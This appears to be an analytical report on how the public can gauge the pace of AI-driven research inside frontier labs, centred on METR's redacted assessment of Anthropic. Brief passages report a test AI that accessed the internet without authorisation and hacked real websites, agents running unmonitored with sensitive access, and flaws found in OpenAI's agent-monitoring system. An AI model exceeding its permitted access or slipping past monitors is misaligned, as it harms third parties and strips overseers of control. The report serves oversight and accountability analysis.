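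| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same kind of summaries, on a schedule the office accepts; critical incidents within 72 hours; developers' identities and main owners | The framework; risk summaries once a company deploys a model; a list of large developers; an annual report from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The framework; serious incidents; Model Reports, if internal models count as being on the market | Summaries of frameworks and Model Reports where necessary for managing systemic risks |
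| US executive order | Access to some models for up to 30 days before partners get them, if the company agrees | Almost nothing so far |
| Securities law | Mainly what the company files publicly, plus tips to the SEC | Facts and risks that matter to investors, from companies that sell shares to the public |

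## What outside evaluators are shown and what they may publish

Until audits begin in Illinois in 2028, independent researchers generally need a company's permission to see its internal records. A fact reaches the public through them only if someone at the company noticed and recorded it, the company shared it, the researchers had time to examine it, and the company allowed them to publish it.

Some information never reaches evaluators because the company itself has overlooked it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an Anthropic test in which the AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records, so an evaluator who had interviewed its staff before then would not have learned about it.

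### How much access evaluators get

In the lighter arrangements, an evaluator gets brief access to one model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one staff interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access to the model. It then drafted the summary that appeared in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could edit the draft before METR approved the final text, and readers can't tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

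METR's assessment of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, roughly half a person-year. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

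METR apparently did not get to use the unreleased models. Lorica writes only that METR lacked unrestricted access to them, which leaves open limited use. But Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked nor got to run the models itself, so it relied on interviews and Anthropic's records. The benchmark scores for those models are therefore Anthropic's own. For the *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year, METR did have access to internal models at four companies.

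According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. For example, METR learned when each model became available to most employees. These dates let METR place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Anthropic also withdrew METR's planned check of how the company splits its computing power between capabilities and safety. It did so partway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion on the topic. This is a bigger loss than a redaction, because after a redaction someone outside the company still knows the answer. The split matters for the steady-progress scenario, in which safety work has to keep up with new capabilities. Anthropic may have disliked what the check would show, or may just have found it burdensome.

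Two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, so METR's greater access won't necessarily let the public see more.

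METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as Anthropic, as partners in trial risk assessments. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version running up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. The figures on acceleration below come from Anthropic alone.

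### What METR's figures measure

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those with a clear goal and a result someone can grade. AP (2026) omitted this restriction when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

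The published figures answer several different questions, and their ranges cover different kinds of error.

| Figure | What it measures | What the range or estimate reflects |
|---|---|---|
| About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | Judgement of most of the team, using redacted evidence as well |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, relative to before | Error in each model's score |
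| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same | Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are |
| 1.4 | The same, with models from all developers included | One alternative analysis |
| About 80% | Share of the current acceleration due to AI | METR's subjective estimate |
| About 12 | How much faster staff thought the best internal model made their own work in October | Average of informal polls |

The capability index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The estimated rate of progress on the index is now 1.9 times the old rate. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It would look just as precise if METR had put the wrong models into the calculation or if the index's scale were unsound.

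Test scores are hard to convert into a rate of progress because nobody can directly observe how much harder one task is than another. Suppose a developer's best model solves 50% of a set of tasks, then 70% a year later and 90% the year after that. For simplicity, this example assumes that each model solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none above it. If the tasks are evenly spread from easy to hard, progress was steady. If their difficulty follows a bell curve, with few very hard tasks, progress was 1.44 times as fast in the second year as in the first.

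METR tried several assumptions of this kind, and most fit the data about equally well. Every version gives a figure above 1, so the index is decent evidence that progress sped up, but it gives little indication of whether the speed-up was modest or very large. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (the best models already solve most of the tasks). The scale therefore matters more, because only a few hard tasks are left for comparing the newest models.

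The estimate of 1.4 raises a different doubt. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for why the figure falls when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is just a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are presumably the misleading ones. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could also make the later rise look bigger than it was.

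Mowshowitz writes that including the latest unreleased models, by contrast, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With only the public models, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grew as before. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. This difference is important for the surge scenario, and someone who followed only Anthropic's product launches would have had much less reason to believe in a lasting change.

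#### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR rules out faster growth in training compute, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025. It thinks AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the other factors alone would have raised the pace to only 1.2 times the old rate.

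The 80% is the least certain of METR's main conclusions. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, which could be because the answer differs between teams. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

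METR treated the twelvefold figure from the staff polls as very loose evidence, since employees had voted with emoji reactions on Slack. The figure does not necessarily contradict a twofold speed-up in progress. In Redwood Research's model from earlier in the year, an uplift of 12 would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast, near the top of what METR would find unsurprising. With a labour exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.55, the same uplift would exactly double the pace. But the true uplift is probably well below 12, given the earlier evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

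AI currently mostly helps people do research. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully autonomously, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could.

### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe publicly:

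- key intermediate measures of progress
- estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result)
- details of bottlenecks, which could stop the acceleration
- details of forecasts for future models.

METR notes that some redactions are hard even to describe without giving away the information it had agreed to withhold.

The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can compare METR's overall estimate of 2 with the index's 1.9 and see how the assumptions change it. They have much less evidence for the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would be among the best evidence for it. According to Lorica, METR also saw no obvious obstacle to progress speeding up further in the coming year. This is probably the most important finding for the surge scenario,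 but readers have to trust METR on it because Anthropic redacted the details.

Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR is more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations. That evidence could be the most informative available and still leave a lot of doubt. The redactions should probably raise an outsider's estimate of acceleration only slightly, since METR had already taken the hidden evidence into account when it settled on a factor of about 2.

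### The two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a company can disclose voluntarily. The public version discusses two internal models, called Model 1 and Model 2. Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and planned to use it only internally. The report also describes a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, was impressed that it had told the public so much.

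A company could also build a model that is much more useful for research without the capability index showing it. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Anthropic's other models on the index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The test must be somewhat noisy or narrow, because Mythos 5 was supposed to be better than Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic specialised Model 2 for internal work.

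The public version was less informative about the pace of research. It said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read put the central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR also used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of the company's leading indicators, and got 1.97.

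The public statement is consistent with all of this, since 1.97 is less than 2. But someone who read it without the private figures could reasonably have guessed 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, and the change would have done Anthropic very little harm. A competitor could not have learned how to train a better model from a rounded number, and the company was already publishing the upper limit.

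METR had access to the private version because it reviewed the report's section on automated research as part of the larger assessment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also request an outside review of a risk report, but did not do so in August.

Such reviews can improve the public record, though slowly. In May, METR wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's February report would not have been enough to persuade it of the report's conclusion, and that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using the much more capable Mythos Preview for over two months.

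### Whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold

A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at that level. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions. The company must see, or expect to see, capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly result from AI automating that research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

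In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

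On the public evidence, it is about as likely as not that Anthropic had met the threshold on observed progress. METR's central estimate of the speed-up is right at 2, and it would be as surprised by 1.3 as by 3. But METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained period before AI helped much. If progress was unusually slow during part of METR's baseline, the speed-up measured against the policy's baseline would be smaller. Non-AI factors also account for perhaps a fifth of the acceleration, and it isn't obvious from the policy whether to subtract them.

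The August report's figure might also measure something slightly different from METR's. Benzinga describes Anthropic's claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR estimates that progress in October was 2 times the old pace and would have been about 1.2 times that pace without the additional help from AI, a ratio of 1.67. The ratio to progress without any AI would be higher, because AI was already helping a little before October 2025. So a twofold speed-up over an earlier period does not by itself refute a claim that AI makes research less than twice as fast.

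The threshold is easier to meet if expected progress counts. If the pace is already near 2 and nothing obvious will stop it from rising, it is reasonable to expect it to pass 2. But counting expected progress also makes Anthropic's statement harder to check, because the statement is based partly on what the company expects from future models, and METR could not publish details of forecasts.

If the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, as METR thought plausible, investors and the public learned of it almost four months later. METR considered the risks from those models low, so the delay probably did little harm, but the same delay would be more worrying with models that could take over more of the research.

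### How far to trust conclusions without the evidence

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the executive responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions after METR published. According to Brinsa, citing an AP report, he wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but argued that the missing details were sensitive business information and might help competitors speed up.

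This is a good reason to withhold some of the evidence. If a particular method caused much of the algorithmic progress, publishing it would help every competitor, and anyone worried about a surge should not want that. It is a weaker reason to withhold broad estimates, such as the range of Anthropic's forecasts, though rivals might learn even from these which investments are worthwhile. Only METR and Anthropic have seen the withheld evidence, so nobody else can judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

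METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it might hesitate to say that a redaction went too far. The lack of a public complaint about a redaction is therefore only weak evidence that the redaction was justified.

In September, before the assessment came out, Cotra argued that evaluators should aim to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She considers companies' current claims too vague to verify, so she wants evaluators to focus on producing new evidence, much as scientists do.

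Cotra gives several reasons for making this evidence public. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists have different incentives from company employees, who gain more from going faster. And if evaluators show their evidence and methods, others can tell which of them do good work, so it is harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

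METR came fairly close to this standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Cotra, who worked on it, says that a careful reader's interpretation should be about as good as hers, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. The assessment at Anthropic fell well short. Much of the difference probably arises because an account of a break-in can describe what agents did without revealing how the company trained them, whereas the best evidence about acceleration concerns training methods. Companies could therefore follow Cotra's advice much more easily for incidents and agents' permissions than for the pace of research, where following it would help most in judging the surge scenario.

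SE Gyges took a harsher view in September 2026, arguing that METR is not an independent check on AI companies. There is a fair amount of support for this. METR works at the companies' invitation, and they give it access and free use of their models. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company during or before this period, and had declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, and an organisation that can't do its work without access from the company arguably does.

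But METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment and had sole control of its methods and conclusions. It used that control to tell the public about the redactions, the dropped check and the misleadingly low impression that the August report gave. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations produced the finding.

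So Gyges is right that METR can't compel a company to show it anything, but the record does not justify dismissing METR's conclusions about what it did see. METR's criticisms of a company deserve the most trust, because METR depends on companies for access and so has a reason to soften them. It is harder to say whether the twofold speed-up counts as a criticism. It alarms people worried about a surge, but a company about to sell shares may be happy for investors to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

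Giving the same evaluator more access would not resolve this. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. If a second team separately examined the evidence Anthropic redacted and also concluded that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, readers would have much better reason to believe that estimate, even without seeing the evidence.

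## What can be inferred from public data

Outsiders without special access can still test released models, count chip shipments and read companies' financial accounts. They can use this information to estimate some of what happens inside the companies, but the estimates usually come late and have wide error ranges.

### Capability indices

Different models have taken different tests, and some tests are harder than others. A capability index therefore has to estimate how good the models are and how hard the tests are at the same time. For mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) assumes that a model answers a question correctly with probability

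σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the recorded answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index works on a similar principle with benchmarks from several fields. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

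Epoch AI used this index to check whether progress had sped up. It took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

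Epoch AI also resampled the data to see how much the result depended on particular models. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and for its date from March 2023 to August 2024. So there is fairly strong evidence that progress sped up, but the size and date of the speed-up are uncertain. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

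In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted more kinds of curve to four measures. The index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics scores all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and another for all other models. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The WeirdML data began only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. But the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in research judgement may have sped up much less.

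Epoch AI has since extended the data to August 2026, and finds that the record score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Its figures give a rate of 14.8 points a year from then until GPT-5, and 14.9 from GPT-5 until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates show no sign of a second speed-up across the industry, but the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone means the later rate could be about a quarter higher or lower.

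This seems hard to reconcile with the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's internal scores. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts still running in late 2026, offers an explanation by splitting the index by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. This is a serious alternative to METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration, because coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up. Public scores can't settle the question, though METR also had evidence from inside Anthropic.

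Indices of released models also date each model by its release. If a company cut its release lag from four months to two over the course of a year, the public would see 14 months of progress in 12, an apparent speed-up of 17%. A growing lag would hide a real speed-up.

A high benchmark score doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

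### Chips, data centres and accounts

Computing power is easier to trace than research, because companies have to buy chips, house them and supply them with electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Shipments limit how much computing power companies can have, but they don't show which company runs the chips or what it uses them for.

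Raw computing power is also a poor guide to how many agents the chips can run, since memory and communication between chips matter too. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Outsiders can also estimate a data centre's computing capacity from its electricity supply. If a site can draw one gigawatt, and each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling and networking, the site can power about 700,000 H100s. Its capacity would be twice that if it used newer chips that do twice as much work per watt, or half that if half the building were still empty.

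Physical estimates also cover Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But this compares only two data centres, and a developer can spread its work across many.

The usual estimate of the computation in a single training run is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. DeepSeek published both figures for its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two figures together, then by six, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

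OpenAI has not published these figures for GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 falls within that range, so outsiders can't tell from the estimate whether the law covers GPT-5.

A company's accounts give an upper limit on its research spending. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The total includes the cost of serving customers, and there is no public figure for the research share. The estimate below therefore assumes that research accounts for 30% to 70% of the total and that computing costs $1 to $3 per H100-equivalent hour.

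| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share for research (assumed) | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Cost per H100-hour (assumed) | $3 | $1.75 | $1 |
| H100s running nonstop for research | 0.45 million | 1.3 million | 3.2 million |

The last row divides the research spending by the hourly cost and by the 2,208 hours in the quarter. For example, $5 billion / $1.75 / 2,208 = 1.3 million. The sevenfold range comes from guesses about two inputs, so it isn't a statistical interval. It would be wider if much of the "infrastructure" were not computing. Even if Anthropic had spent everything on research at the lowest price, it could have run only about 4.5 million H100s.

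If the chips achieve 30% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the middle estimate implies enough computing capacity to repeat GPT-5's training more than 40 times in three months, based on Epoch AI's central figure for GPT-5's training compute. Anthropic's accounts would look the same whether it used that capacity for one enormous training run or for thousands of small experiments, and whether people or AI agents designed them.

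### Leaks and staff statements

Insiders sometimes reveal the missing input. Epoch AI estimated that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 2.7 × 10^25 operations. It based this on assumptions about chip prices and a blog post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". But "a few" could mean two or five, which changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5.

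A launch presentation for xAI's Grok 4 implied that the company had used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI treated this as the top of its estimated range and 10% as the bottom.

That caution is sensible because companies have an incentive to impress investors. A remark deserves more weight if it is specific enough to be proved wrong later, or if it embarrasses the speaker's company. Several leaks that agree are stronger evidence than one, unless they all come from the same person. Still, leaks are the only source discussed here that could directly reveal delegation.

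### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which outsiders could not have worked out by any of these methods. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the data would show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

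To measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining, researchers show it text held out of its training and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum being averaged and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, so a lower loss means better predictions.

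OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

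The record let outsiders calculate how fast pretraining had improved. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the released models, much as Epoch AI had done with its index. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten. The record also includes an unreleased internal model, which METR left out of the fit.

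Outsiders could also separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The two models are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI must have made nearly all of that progress through later training and by letting models reason for longer before answering.

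The loss record can therefore miss much of the progress in AI models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as the record score for such models (95% interval of 35% to 75%). This suggests that loss misses roughly half of progress, though Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to closed models.

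#### Why the loss fell faster

AI may have caused the break in the trend by speeding up OpenAI's research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more mundane cause, which is that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved its pretraining problems, OpenAI could have applied the ideas it had accumulated and computing power it already had. This account relies on industry reports and on a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that a model code-named Spud combined two years of research. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in the trend.

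The earlier data give this explanation some support. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a year apart, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them. Since February 2026 it has fallen only about twice as fast, so much of the sevenfold difference comes from the flat years in between.

Anthropic's loss curve was published on 4 December. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less marked than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. The two companies used different data, so their losses are not directly comparable. Catching up probably explains a large part of OpenAI's acceleration, but AI could have helped it catch up.

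If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog runs out, but it could continue or steepen if AI is doing more of the research with each generation. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a bit over five months at the recent pace, but more than three years at the old one.

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, a plot OpenAI did not include. It would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, but not whether people or AI found those methods.

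The measurement could also be misleading. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and that the test set is small. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts. Because the test text is all code, training on more code could lower the loss without making the model much better at anything else.

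Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index shows a break in trend in early 2026. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that OpenAI's balance between this skill and pretraining has changed over time. Until someone tests this, a sevenfold faster fall in loss is poor evidence that overall capabilities are improving close to seven times as fast.

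### Which hidden quantities these methods reach

| Method | Best internal model | Progress speed-up | Research done by AI | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability indices | A minimum, from released models | Yes, after the release lag | No | No |
| Chips, data centres, electricity | Limits the size of training runs | Only the part due to more hardware | Limits the number of agents | No |
| Company accounts | Limits spending on training | Only the part due to more spending | No | No |
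| Leaks and staff statements | Sometimes | Unverified claims | Anecdotes | Anecdotes |
| Published pretraining loss | Pretraining only | Pretraining only | No | No |

The closest public substitutes for measuring how much of a company's research AI does are studies of work that anyone can inspect. In one, described in METR's *Notes*, METR sorted contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, by whether people or AI agents made them. Another study looks for faster discovery in public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These studies can show that AI has become useful for research, but AI's share of the work inside a company could be lower, because the company's projects may be much harder to automate than a contest with a clear score, or higher, because it may have better internal models.

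Public data doesn't show, even indirectly, how much a company delegates to its AI agents. A company whose staff approve every important decision could buy the same chips, spend the same amount and release equally capable models on the same day as one whose agents run unattended.

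## How the missing evidence tilts public judgement

Outsiders' judgements become biased when the evidence that gets out of AI companies is a skewed sample, or when outsiders give it the wrong weight. Merely having less evidence than company staff would make them less certain, but not biased.

### Strong, weak and worthless signs

An example with invented probabilities shows how much weight different signs deserve. Suppose that either AI is sharply speeding up its own development or progress is steady, and that each hypothesis starts at 50%. Company staff can check for an internal sign that appears with probability 0.8 if AI is speeding things up and 0.1 if progress is steady. The sign is 8 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Someone who sees the sign should move from even odds to odds of 8 to 1, or a probability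 of about 89%, that AI is speeding up its own development.

The public gets a later and less clear sign, such as a jump in the benchmark scores of released models. This sign appears with probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.3 under the second, so it raises a reader's probability for the first hypothesis only to 62.5%. A company might also boast that AI is transforming its research. If it would be equally likely to do so under both hypotheses, the boast should not change anyone's estimate.

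| Evidence | Probability if AI is speeding up progress | Probability if progress is steady | Belief in a speed-up if the evidence appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal sign | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 18% |
| Public sign | 0.5 | 0.3 | 62.5% | 42% |
| Boast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

If the speed-up is real, staff who reason correctly will on average end up 75% confident that it is (0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 18%), and outsiders who reason just as well will end up 52% confident. An outsider who has barely changed their mind is therefore not necessarily complacent.

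This also helps explain why public disagreements about AI last so long. After seeing the public sign, someone who started at 10% moves to 16%, and someone who started at 90% moves to 94%. If both could see two independent internal signs, they would be at 88% and 99.8%.

Four independent public signs would provide about as much evidence as one internal sign, since (5/3)^4 = 7.7. But public signs are rarely independent. Epoch AI notes that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, about six months after growth in Epoch's own capability index did. Both measures rely heavily on programming tasks and cover many of the same models, so the second finding adds less than a different kind of evidence would.

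### What silence means

Outsiders can also learn from what a company doesn't publish. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that people can infer bad news from silence. In a simple example, ten sellers have goods that range in quality from 1 to 10. Each seller can prove its quality for free, none can fake the proof, and buyers know that every seller has proof. If all ten stayed silent, buyers would assume the average quality, 5.5, so sellers with a quality of 6 or more would speak up. Buyers would then assume that the silent ones average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would speak up too. This continues until only the seller with a quality of 1 is silent, and buyers correctly infer its quality.

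In 1985, Ronald Dye pointed out an exception for cases where a seller may have no evidence to show. If buyers can't tell such a seller from one that is hiding something, they take silence as only a mildly bad sign, so a seller with bad news can do better by withholding it.

Both results apply to the invented example. Suppose a company wants to reassure people, so it publishes its finding only if the internal sign is absent. If there is a 0.5 probability that it has looked for the sign, it stays silent with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 if AI is speeding up progress, and 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 if progress is steady. Silence then raises the probability that AI is speeding up progress to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.55) = 62%. If the company has certainly looked, silence raises it to 89%, the same as seeing the sign would.

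A company's silence about a result is stronger evidence that the result is bad when outsiders know the company measured it. Outsiders know that Anthropic scores its internal models on a capability index, because METR has seen the scores. But perhaps no company has measured how many planted flaws its human reviewers catch, so silence about that is much weaker evidence of a bad result.

A company may also stay silent because disclosure can help competitors. Suppose it has certainly looked, but half the time it keeps the result secret for commercial reasons, whatever the result. Silence then brings the probability of the first hypothesis to 62% again, because trade secrets make silence less informative, just as ignorance does.

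To interpret a company's silence, readers also need to know which result it would like to publish. A company that is about to sell shares may want investors to believe that AI is speeding up its research. If there is a 50% chance that it has looked for the sign, and it would publish only if it found the sign, its silence lowers the probability of the first hypothesis to 39%. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was addressing both regulators and prospective investors, so outsiders could have argued either way about what its silence meant.

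Vague statements can be read in the same way. If Anthropic could have shown in August that AI made its research only 1.2 times as fast, it would have had a good reason to say so instead of saying only that the factor was below 2. A reader who reasoned like Grossman and Milgrom would have guessed a number close to 2, which matches the private version that Brinsa describes. But Dye's exception also applied, since Anthropic might not have had a precise estimate.

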